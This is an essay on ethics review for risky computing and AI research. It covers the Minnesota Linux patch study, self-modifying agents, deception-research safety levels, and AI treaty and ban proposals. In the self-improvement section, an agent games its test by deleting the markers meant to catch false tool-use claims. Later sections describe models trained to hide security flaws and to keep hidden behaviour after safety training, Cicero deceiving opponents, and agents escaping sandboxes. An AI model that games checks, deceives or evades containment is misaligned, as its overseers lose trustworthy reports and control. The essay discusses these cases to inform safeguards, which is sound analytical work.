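Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Maintainers check each patch before accepting it, and some do this unpaid in the evenings. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get a security flaw past the maintainers. They used anonymous email accounts to send small fixes that also introduced bugs, and called these patches "hypocrite commits".

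Wu and Lu sent only five patches in the experiment, and one of those was an ordinary fix that they had sent from the wrong account, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. They meant another to contain a bug, but they got the bug wrong and the patch was valid. The other three had real bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of them, although not always because they had noticed the bug.

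Nobody consulted an IRB about the study until it was over. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, had already accepted the paper, and its reviewers had ranked it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but the others didn't pursue it. When the abstract appeared on Twitter in November 2020 and people objected, the conference's chairs told the researchers to consult Minnesota's IRB. The board decided the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper. The following May, IEEE S&P (2021) called the late request a mistake and said the researchers had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment.

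The board's answer was still defensible, because the Common Rule covers people about whom a researcher obtains information, and Wu and Lu wanted to learn about a procedure for checking code. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, summarizes a workshop on harm to bystanders where a similar example came up. A professor wrote to 200 top restaurants claiming that a diner had gotten severe food poisoning, to see how the managers would respond. A chef or waiter could have lost their job over the letters, but the study was about organizations, so an IRB might never have seen it.

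The dispute grew much larger in April 2021, when the same research group sent the kernel developers patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, asked the others to stop accepting patches from anyone at the University of Minnesota and to re-examine earlier ones, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The computer science department suspended the research the day it learned the details, according to the university's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021).

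Lu, Wu and a colleague apologized in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021). They explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been looking for bad patches. Kroah-Hartman answered that there was nothing to discuss until the university took the steps the Linux Foundation had demanded. These included withdrawing the paper, which the researchers did before the conference could vote on retracting it.

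Wu and Lu could have asked one or two senior kernel developers for permission and kept the experiment secret from everyone else, so the need for secrecy was a weak excuse for not asking. Companies do the same when they test their staff with fake phishing emails, getting a manager's permission and telling nobody else.

No flawed code from the experiment reached the kernel, so the damage was mostly wasted time, which was considerable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, developers had to re-review 435 contributions from people connected with the university, nearly all of them submitted in good faith. The ban also affected everyone at Minnesota who wanted to contribute to Linux but had nothing to do with the study.

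Giacomo Tesio, a programmer, replied to the apology that the researchers deserved thanks for exposing a real weakness, and that such tests only work if nobody knows about them. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, answered that everyone already knew the project had too few reviewers, and that the researchers had spent their time setting traps for those reviewers instead of helping them. Tesio would have the better argument if the study had discovered something important, but IEEE S&P reexamined the patches and found that they did not provide convincing evidence for the paper's main claims.

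Review before the experiment could well have changed the outcome here, because the researchers were not hiding their work from the university and a safer design was available. The conference's committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have had at least as much scientific value. A reviewer who knew how open-source projects work could have quickly suggested this. Minnesota's IRB, however, would probably have given the same answer in July 2020 as it gave that winter, so earlier review by the same board would have fixed only the timing. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study of ethics procedures at security conferences, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work had also complained that, in general, ethical evaluation often happens only after the research and IRBs lack technical expertise.

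### Agents that rewrite their own code

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a self-improving agent built by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change is an improvement. Useful proofs of this kind are very hard to find, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead:

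1. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one.
2. It picks an agent from the archive, and that agent edits its own code to produce a new version.
3. The new version tries to solve a set of programming problems.
4. If the new version still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive and may produce versions of its own. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

Each agent is a language model plus the code around it, such as its tools for viewing and editing files. The DGM changes this code but doesn't retrain the model, and it can't alter the process that maintains the archive and chooses which agents to modify.

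The share of problems the agents solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers ran the agents in environments isolated from other systems (sandboxes), limited their running time, and had people monitor the process.

They also reported some cheating in an experiment where they asked the DGM to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. This damaged only the experiment's own measurements, but the same behavior would be dangerous if the agent could edit the code that kept it isolated. A safeguard for such an agent therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

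Later systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also modify its own procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers two others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by estimating how well their descendants will perform, because an agent with an ordinary score may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is working on a task. These designs would be harder to review, because someone who read Live-SWE-Agent's code before a task would not have seen the changes it made during the task, and a modest test score at the start of a Huxley-Gödel run is weak evidence of what the run will produce.

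Universities can do dangerous work of this kind even if they can't afford to train the most capable models. The DGM's researchers used existing models, without training any, and more than doubled the scores on both tests. A small group can rent a model from a company or download one that its developer has made freely available, and each new model gives the same experiment a more capable starting point. A company that rents out a model can watch for abuse and close accounts, but researchers who run a downloaded copy have to watch for abuse themselves.

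Coding scores show an agent's skill at finding and changing faulty code, which is part of what an attacker needs, but they don't show that it could break into a hospital's computers or would try to. A project's budget is a poor guide to how far a program could spread, since Morris needed only an ordinary student's access. For an experiment like the DGM, it is more useful to know what the agents can connect to than how well they code or how much the project cost.

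Prior review would probably have changed little about the DGM experiment, because the researchers had already isolated it. A reviewer could have checked that the sandbox worked, which might have been worth a day's delay. The same check would be more useful for a group with less experience, or for an experiment whose agents needed access to live websites.

### Why harm to outsiders is different

The argument for review starts from consent. A volunteer in a drug trial reads a form and can refuse, but the administrators who spent the night of November 2 fighting the worm had no such choice. At the OHRP workshop, the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argued that the principles of the Belmont Report cover an experiment's risks to bystanders as well as to subjects. Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, added that people who don't know about an experiment can't take precautions. She thought this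 mattered most for unusual risks, because people already have some idea of how to protect themselves from common ones.

Experiments can also put people at risk, not just machines. Encore, a study of internet censorship published in 2015, used code on web pages to make visitors' browsers try to load sites that their governments might block. Critics worried about what could happen to visitors in repressive countries if the authorities noticed. If a visitor were imprisoned, an apology afterward would not undo the harm.

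Some damage can't be undone, and a researcher may quickly lose the power to limit it. Within hours of releasing his worm, Morris regretted it and knew how to block it, but he couldn't get the message out. A self-improving agent that copied itself to outside machines could be worse, because a remedy for the first version might not work on later, altered copies.

The researcher also gains from going ahead, while other people bear much of the risk. Wu and Lu had a paper accepted at a leading conference, and their experiment made extra work for the maintainers. People who build a program also tend to trust their own estimate of what it will do, as Morris trusted his one-in-seven figure. Someone with no stake in the project can ask what happens if the estimate is wrong, even if they are no cleverer than the researcher.

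The risk to outsiders need not be zero. Holly Fernandez Lynch, another medical ethicist at the workshop, compared two standards. The first is the minimal-risk limit that generally applies to studies without consent, and it would be consistent to extend it to bystanders. The second, the law of negligence, is looser and lets people impose risks on strangers if they behave reasonably, considering the value of the activity and the safer alternatives. Both standards should allow a program that visits public web pages slowly enough not to burden the sites, since websites receive automated visits all the time, but neither would allow a worm.

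Fernandez Lynch also described a 2017 case in which NIH asked experts whether it should fund a study that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The experts thought the volunteers could reasonably accept the risk. But they advised NIH not to go ahead at that time, because nobody knew how long a volunteer would remain infectious and the virus could harm the fetus of a woman outside the study. The review worked partly because the experts understood the hazard, and they could have given different advice once someone had measured how long people stayed infectious.

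### Whether other safeguards are enough

Critics of prior review can point out that harming strangers' computers is already a crime. *Cornell Student Indicted Over Mass Computer Virus* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that Morris was the first person charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO had doubted that prosecutors could easily win such a case, but they won a conviction, which the Second Circuit upheld. The court ruled that the government had to prove that Morris intentionally entered other people's computers without permission, but not that he intended any damage.

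Under that ruling, the law might not apply when a self-improving agent unexpectedly breaks into a stranger's machine, because the researcher may have intended neither the entry nor the damage. Punishing Morris also did little for the worm's victims, since his fine was about a tenth of what one government laboratory said it had lost.

Misconduct rules could cover more, since a university can punish carelessness, as Cornell did. But the Minnesota researchers had apparently broken no clear rule, and the quickest penalty was the developers' ban on the whole university. Misconduct rules will work better if researchers know in advance what counts as careless, so universities need written standards for risky experiments, whether or not a committee reviews the work.

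Containment removes the need for a committee in most projects, but somebody still has to check the isolation and decide about projects that can't be isolated. A closed network would have been the right answer for the worm, a simulated project for the Linux patches, and a sandbox for the DGM. Containment is also cheaper than committee review, because a university can buy a few isolated machines and tell people to use them, and nobody has to wait for a meeting. However, researchers sometimes choose not to use containment, or think they have it when they don't. For example, an agent's sandbox might still allow it to download software from the internet. Some questions also can't be answered inside a contained system.

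Critics can also say that most of the danger is in companies, which have the strongest models and far more computers. This is probably true, and university review would not reduce that danger. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA had the same limit, since they did not bind private firms. But a university is responsible for what its own members do, and the worm's harm to its victims was no smaller because a company could have done worse. The objection is more useful as a warning that review could make outsiders less safe if it drove researchers to move their experiments to a company with no review.

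The most serious drawback of prior review may be that it delays safety research. Testing whether an agent would copy itself to another machine requires giving it the opportunity, and the people most likely to run such a test are trying to prevent that copying elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Herington told the OHRP workshop that canceling a risky study can move the risk to other people, such as patients who needed the treatment. Delaying a test of an agent that the public already uses could likewise move the risk to the public.

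USENIX Security, one of the four leading conferences in security research, made ethics sections compulsory in 2025. The change surprised many authors, and Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. Some of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too many rules would encourage people to have a chatbot write the section.

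The delay to safety research would depend on which experiments needed review. Requiring approval for every project with an AI agent would cause considerable delay, most of which would protect nobody. If only tests that could reach outside systems needed approval, researchers could do the earlier work in a sandbox while they waited, and the reviewer could learn more about the agent from the results than from a written plan.

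## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to review or restrict AI research

A review system's trigger, the feature that brings a project under review, mostly determines how much harmless research the system delays. People who wanted more oversight of AI research in 2025 and 2026 suggested very different triggers. Some would review a project if it builds a system that deceives people, and others if it needs a lot of computing power. The most ambitious would ban any research that could lead to machines far more capable than humans.

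### Deception Research Levels

Some researchers train AI systems to deceive, usually to learn how to detect or prevent deception. The European Union's AI Act bans the marketing and use of systems that deceive people in ways that cause significant harm, but it exempts research done before a system reaches the market. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) argue that researchers are therefore free to study deception but have no shared standard for doing it safely. They propose four Deception Research Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that set the precautions for working with different germs.

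Reviewers first decide whether a project involves deception. By their definition, a system deceives someone if it intentionally gets them to accept a false claim and does not itself act as though the claim were true. A tester can apply this definition from the system's behavior alone, by changing whether the claim is true and seeing whether the system responds differently. The definition covers misleading people with true statements, but not honest errors.

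The reviewer then gives the project a score from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Pillar implication:** how many of five ethical principles misuse could violate. The principles are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which means that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it.
- **Severity:** how bad the harm could be, however unlikely.
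- **Reversibility:** whether anyone could undo the harm.
- **Scale:** how many people it could affect.
- **Vulnerability:** whether it would fall on people who are less able to protect themselves, such as children.

The highest score decides the level, because an average could hide one serious danger. A project with four 1s and a 3 therefore goes to level 3. But a single overestimate can raise the level, while a single underestimate often changes nothing. Suppose a project deserves a 1 on all five dimensions, and a reviewer has a 10% chance of scoring each one too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that the project is placed too high is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Starace and colleagues call the rule deliberately conservative and leave open how often it would rate projects too high.

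Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds its own.

| Level | Example | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program that bluffs at Liar's Poker | Ethics committee approval, a written description of the deception, disclosure in publications |
| 2 | A game-playing agent that lies in ordinary language | Isolated code storage with a log of who opens it, publication of methods only in general terms |
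| 3 | A model that hides security flaws in the code it writes | Work on detection and countermeasures, registration, monitoring, a way to shut the system down, outside review before publication |
| 4 | A system that drafts laws and hides which company benefits | Vetted staff, notice to the government, an outside security audit, redacted or restricted publication |

Even level 1, the scheme's category for minimal risk, requires approval from an ethics committee. A student who wants to teach a program to bluff at cards would have to submit a plan and wait. Committees would receive many harmless projects, just as they received exempt surveys after 1995.

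### One experiment from scores to duties

The scheme is easiest to judge on a real experiment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then began to behave badly on subjects that had nothing to do with code. Starace and colleagues scored the experiment as follows:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
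|---|---|---|
| Pillar implication | 3 | The model does no good, harms users and hides what it is doing |
| Severity | 2 | Programmers can usually repair the flaws |
| Reversibility | 2 | Nobody can fully undo a data leak, but standard responses limit the damage |
| Scale | 1 | Each victim has to use the code |
| Vulnerability | 2 | Novice programmers are unlikely to notice the flaws |

The average is 2, but the 3 puts the experiment at level 3. Under the scheme, Betley's team would have needed ethics approval, a registered project with a named person in charge, and regular reports to an oversight body. They would have had to keep the code in isolated storage, set limits at which the experiment stopped automatically, and be able to delete every copy of the model. They would also have had to develop ways to detect and counter the hidden flaws, and publish these with the finding. Outside reviewers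 would have read the paper before publication, and the team might have had to withhold details.

The 3 is open to question. Starace and colleagues justify it partly by the fact that the model has no beneficial purpose. But the purpose of the research was different from the purpose of the model, and the research found something that everyone who trains models needs to know. Their scheme is supposed to ignore researchers' intentions, so it is odd to count the lack of a good purpose against a project. They also cite the model's unpredictable behavior, which a reviewer could not have known about before the experiment. (The score might have been 3 anyway, since the model was designed to conceal flaws from users.)

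The duty to develop a defense could do more damage. In another experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden harmful behavior and found that standard safety training didn't remove it. Starace and colleagues also put this experiment at level 3, and admit that the duty requires researchers to solve a problem no one in the field yet knows how to solve. If a university applied the duty strictly, a researcher who found a danger but no defense against it could not publish a warning.

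### Whether scoring misuse means reviewing knowledge

All five dimensions concern what could happen if someone misused the deceptive mechanism. The system at level 4 rewrote amendments to real bills in Congress until a second AI system could no longer identify which company would benefit. It scored 4 on reversibility because a law is hard to repeal, and 4 on scale because laws affect everyone. But those harms would occur only if lobbyists copied the method and legislators passed the results. The experiment itself needed little more containment than any other program that produces text.

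The scoring mostly turns review of an experiment into review of knowledge. This is easy to miss when the scoring is compared with biosafety, because a dangerous germ can infect a laboratory worker even if the biologist never publishes, and the 1976 DNA guidelines dealt with that kind of accident. The higher levels restrict publication because locking a laboratory does not stop strangers from using a published method of deception.

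Starace and colleagues reply that nobody can verify a researcher's intentions, and that a published method will reach people who don't share them. This is a good reason to judge a system by what it can do, but not by what strangers could do with the paper. A university could limit its review to whom the system will be able to deceive while the experiment is running. Several of the level 3 safeguards, such as network isolation and automatic stopping points, would suit that review well.

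The trigger also misses some dangerous work. A self-improving agent on the open internet would need no review if it deceived nobody. Deception can also appear unplanned, as it did with Meta's Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero misled opponents although its designers had trained it to be largely honest. Starace and colleagues concede that their scheme would not have flagged it at the outset.

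Nobody outside the team has tested whether different reviewers would give the same scores. The team's rating of its own work suggests that they might not. The team built a game character that misleads AI players. It gave the project a 2 on every dimension, including reversibility, but said the method had no demonstrated defense. Hubinger's experiment got a 3 for reversibility largely because defenses had failed. The team argues that its character is closely tied to one game, which may be a fair distinction. But it also writes that the method transfers directly to any setting involving persuasion, and direct transfer is one of its own criteria for level 3.

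Starace and colleagues see the scheme as an alternative to banning deception research. Deception appears in capable models that nobody trained to deceive, so a ban would not get rid of it and would leave defenders ignorant. They propose that institutions adopt the levels voluntarily, but they also want ethics boards, conferences and funders to use them. A researcher who needs all three would find the scheme hard to refuse.

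### Ethics review of computing's environmental impact

Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, propose that ethics committees in Britain also review all "computationally-intensive research", whether or not it involves AI, for the electricity and equipment it uses. Both review research ethics at University College London, and Gold co-chairs its computer science committee.

Gold and Purves first looked for the research ethics policies of the Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive British universities. They found 22 policies, 13 of which mentioned the environment. The wording was mostly vague. Eight policies referred to environmental impact or implications, and only three to harm. Eleven universities mentioned the environment in their misconduct policies, and three of these mentioned it only there. Gold and Purves call the survey illustrative because they read only public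 websites and searched for a single keyword. Still, it supports their complaint that a researcher usually can't tell how much environmental harm would bring a project under review.

Their remedy is a set of four yes-or-no questions. A project would need ethics review if the answer to any of them is yes:

1. Does it involve specialist hardware, such as graphics processors?
2. Does it use cloud computing for reasons of scale or convenience?
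3. Do its algorithms need more computation or storage than typical desktop software?
4. Does it use services that depend on any of these, such as large language models?

The last question would cover a historian who asks a chatbot to translate a letter, and the question about cloud computing might cover a sociologist who keeps interview notes online. Gold and Purves say they want to avoid reviewing every project that uses a computer, but these questions come close to requiring that. They decided against a numerical limit because a project just below it would hardly differ from one just above. The same is true of speed limits, and drivers still benefit from knowing the limit. A threshold in kilowatt-hours would exempt the historian and still include a project that trains large models for months.

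Applicants under review would have to meet seven criteria, including showing that no approach with less computing, or none, could achieve the same result, and that the project uses no more computation than it needs. They would also estimate the project's carbon emissions and explain how long they will keep their data. Reviewers can't judge whether the computation is necessary without judging the method, and a committee of philosophers and nurses may know very little about either.

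Gold and Purves also offer an exercise in which researchers predict whether their project will increase demand for computing infrastructure now, in five years and in ten. The researchers then change each predicted increase to zero and ask whether the research would still be possible or worthwhile. The exercise rests on the view that growth in computing can't continue indefinitely and that some reduction is probably necessary. Many engineers and economists dispute this view of economic growth. It is reasonable to argue for it in a seminar, but researchers shouldn't have to reason from it to get approval for an experiment.

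Gold and Purves want to use the power of ethics committees, which they describe as gatekeepers. They say that universities must prevent abuse of that power, and they warn against a committee shaping research "in its own image". They also worry that researchers will ignore criteria that seem illegitimate. But they are uneasy about the English regulator's attempt to limit the committees' power. Under its guidance on the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, universities may need to ensure that ethics reviews focus on ethical issues and impose no requirements about research quality or reputation. Gold and Purves fear that this will make reviewers timid, and they argue that quality and ethics are hard to separate because poor research wastes resources.

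In principle, reviewing experiments for harm can consistently include their environmental effects. Running an experiment produces emissions whatever the findings, and those emissions affect people who never agreed to it. The hazard comes from the experiment itself, so the objections to reviewing research for the knowledge it might produce don't apply.

The proposal looks like mission creep. One project's emissions are usually a tiny part of a harm that a university also causes by heating buildings and flying people to conferences, and a kilowatt-hour used for research is no worse than any other. A university could cut the total more directly by buying cleaner electricity or giving each department an energy budget, without anyone judging individual studies. Gold and Purves do not estimate how much their reviews would reduce emissions. They also say they place environmental concerns under "ethical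 issues" so that committees may legitimately comment on them. If relabeling a subject can expand a committee's remit, it is hard to see what would limit it.

### Exemptions for university research

Some legislators have instead exempted research from their AI laws. Under the EU AI Act's exemption, someone can build a manipulative chatbot and study it in the laboratory without violating the ban on deceptive systems. According to Starace and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act doesn't cover systems developed only to research deception. The exemption applies to the research activity, so it ends when the system goes on the market.

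New York's exemption also depends on the institution. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models (New York State Senate, *§ 1426. Exceptions*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

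The exemption will probably make little difference at first. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few university projects come near that scale. California's similar law has no such exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but it also targets the most advanced developers.

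The exemption for universities would matter more if legislators copied it into a law that covered smaller experiments. There it would protect small laboratories from paperwork designed for large companies. But the hazard of an experiment doesn't depend on who employs the researcher, and Morris released his worm as a student. Academic freedom is also a poor reason to excuse universities from every duty. The version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A similar rule for universities would require a professor to report that an agent had escaped, but the professor could still choose what to study.

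### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants governments to stop some AI research altogether. Four members of its staff published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI that is much more capable than humans at every mental task. The four staff members expect that such a system would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction.

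The treaty would limit both computing power and ideas. Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so some computer science departments would be close to the limit.

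The restrictions on ideas are in Article VIII. They cover four kinds of research:

- better training methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, or greatly reduce the computing power needed to get there;
- ways to spread training over many places, or to evade the limits on training;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

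An international body would class each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the body monitor and review it. For prohibited topics, the treaty would forbid funding, supervising, teaching and publishing as well as the research itself. Someone who discovered a prohibited training method by accident would have to report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked in these fields, and governments would track their jobs. Penalties might have to be severe.

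Research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrow, but also write that the restrictions must cover all research that might make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Much of the work of machine learning researchers fits that description. Researchers could ask the international body to clarify or change the boundaries, but Article VIII gives them no right to appeal to a court.

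Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips would fail without it. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. To keep the same level of safety, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's machines. A single discovery could force the limit down faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

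This argument is sound if the estimate holds, and it is better than a vague appeal to danger. Anyone who wants a lasting limit on AI capabilities has to explain what they would do about algorithms. But the argument doesn't show that governments could enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues think monitoring would be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also admit that a few researchers with common hardware might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

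Scher and colleagues cite the Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit research. But the biologists there postponed only the most hazardous experiments and did not stop anyone from teaching genetics. The treaty's restrictions are closer to the secrecy orders and export rules for cryptography, which Scher and colleagues also cite. Those controls weakened as the methods became widely known.

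Whether the treaty is justified therefore depends largely on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. If that is right and the treaty would prevent it, losing part of one academic field would be small by comparison, and it is hard to think of a version of academic freedom that would forbid such a treaty. If the chance is far lower, or the ban would only drive the research into secret military programs, the treaty would give two governments control over a science with little benefit. Scher and colleagues don't try to settle how hard it is to make AI safe, although the case for the ban depends on it.

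The treaty may also need to go further than proposed. Its drafters warned that if AI systems could do much of AI research themselves, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Under such controls, a university researcher could need permission to ask a model certain questions. By late 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which urged Congress to act on the automation of AI research.

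### Calls to limit self-improvement

In autumn 2026, the public debate turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. On September 7, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk (Reuters, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). He called for independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026). Three weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, cited Türk in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). The institute wanted countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until researchers had found out how to make it safe.

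That demand is addressed to companies and would not apply to university researchers. Two plans in the US Congress could apply more widely. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The agency would also license model training and set standards for isolated test environments. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges.

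Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

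Neither article mentions an exemption for universities, although Stan had not seen Khanna's bill and the final texts could include one. Khanna's agency would concentrate on four large companies, which suggests that universities aren't the target. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and others may treat universities differently.

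If the bans did apply to universities, their exact wording would matter. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around a language model without changing the model itself. It might fall outside a ban on models that improve themselves, but it fits the description of a system that can modify its own functions. Sanders and Casar's wording could also cover the deceptive models that Betley and Hubinger trained, which Starace and colleagues would allow with safeguards. Both bans, as reported, depend on what a system can do, and a self-modifying agent has the same ability on a sealed network as on the open internet.

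The sponsors have mostly answered companies' objections rather than scholars'. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, and said that other industries don't get to set their own tolerance for risk. The point about risk is a fair reply to a company that wants to regulate itself, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether an isolated agent will try to copy itself. The Future of Life Institute would lift its limit once research had made self-improvement safe. Some of that research requires building and testing self-improving systems, so a ban without an exception for contained experiments would delay it.

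## What a narrow review of AI experiments would look like

A university could write a much narrower rule than any of these proposals. It would require approval only for a few computing experiments, because they could harm outsiders while running. Most parts of such a rule follow from the objections to earlier systems of review, though each part has a drawback.

### Risk as the trigger

In *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review* (2019), Coleman argues that the Common Rule's "generalizable knowledge" standard is ambiguous, includes activities that don't need ethical oversight, and leaves out others that do. Coleman would instead require review of any activity, whether or not it counts as research, that exposes some people to more than minimal risk for the potential benefit of others, at least if a federal agency conducts or supports it.

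Basing review on risk, rather than on whether the work is research, suits computing well. It was never clear whether the Morris worm was research, and the distinction didn't matter to the people whose computers it jammed. Under a risk-based rule, a university's IT department would need the same approval as a professor before releasing a self-copying program. That would also satisfy Hamburger, who accepts licenses for dangerous activities as long as they don't single out researchers.

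Somebody would still have to judge whether a risk was more than minimal. The AAUP defines the risk of a harm as its probability times its gravity, but doubts that anyone will find an informative definition of "minimal". For a new kind of AI agent, the probability is mostly guesswork. A university could avoid much of the guessing by basing that judgment on features that a researcher can check and that most dangerous runs would have.

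### A short list of triggers

A program normally can't damage strangers' computers unless it can reach them, so the rule would cover only programs with outside access. But many harmless projects use agents that search the web. The rule would therefore require review only if the program also had at least one of three other features.

| Feature | What the researcher checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access (always necessary) | Can the program send data to machines or people outside the test without a person approving each message? | Without access, most accidents stay in the laboratory |
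| Copying or changing itself | Can it start copies of itself, edit its own code or retrain its own model during the run? | The program that does the damage may differ from the one the researchers tested |
| Live credentials | Does it hold passwords, keys or payment details for real accounts? | It could act in someone's name or spend their money |
| Scale | Will it run more than 100 agents at once, or send any outside site more than 10,000 requests a day? | Small errors add up |

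The numbers for scale are illustrations, and the university's network engineers would have to choose the real ones. A connection that carries only prompts to a hosted model and the model's answers would not count as outside access, because otherwise the rule would cover much of ordinary AI research. The list refers to programs instead of AI systems because a worm can spread without AI.

Everything else would be exempt from review. Researchers could, for example, train a large model on isolated machines, teach it to deceive, or publish a paper on self-improving agents. A new kind of experiment would also be exempt until somebody showed that it belonged on the list, unlike under the Common Rule. The EU AI Act draws a similar line by exempting research but not testing in real-world conditions.

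Some systems already have several of these features. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that can change its own code and choose which models it uses. One line of the agent, called Hope, interacted with people for months over seven communication channels.

### Who decides whether a trigger applies

The researcher would check the list and, if it didn't cover the project, record the answers and start work the same day. Nobody would have to confirm the answers. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA already give researchers some of this responsibility. According to the University of South Carolina, the lead researcher determines whether an experiment falls in the category that requires only a notice to the biosafety committee.

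Human-subjects research offers some evidence on how well this works. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* describes a pilot study in which researchers used an online questionnaire to determine whether their study needed review, which took less than 15 minutes on average. Of 264 studies, 81% got the same result from the questionnaire as from the IRB. The association suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94% if universities had not been stricter than the rules required (at least 10 cases) and researchers had not misunderstood the exempt categories (up to 23 cases).

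But misunderstandings matter if researchers are to decide for themselves. Adjusting only for the strict universities puts the figure at about 85%. Researchers will probably do better with the computing triggers, because it is easier to tell whether a program holds a password than whether a survey could damage somebody's reputation.

Researchers who decide for themselves whether a project needs review would still make mistakes. *Minimal Risk and Minimal Experience*, a guest post on PRIM&R's blog, objected to rules that rely only on researchers' judgment, because most institutions give researchers just one online tutorial in research ethics. It called for more training and for penalties on institutions that don't monitor the process. A university could meet part of this objection by having an engineer check a random sample of unreviewed projects each year. A researcher who lied about whether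 a project met the conditions for review would face misconduct charges. Some critics of IRBs also support audits. The AAUP cites a 2012 proposal by Robert Klitzman and Paul Appelbaum to review what researchers did instead of what they propose to do.

### What reviewers could ask

Reviewers could ask what the program can reach, who would notice if it did something unexpected, and how quickly the run could be stopped. They could not object to the topic, the likely conclusions or the long-range effects of the findings. They could suggest a safer setup, but the researcher would decide whether it could still answer the research question.

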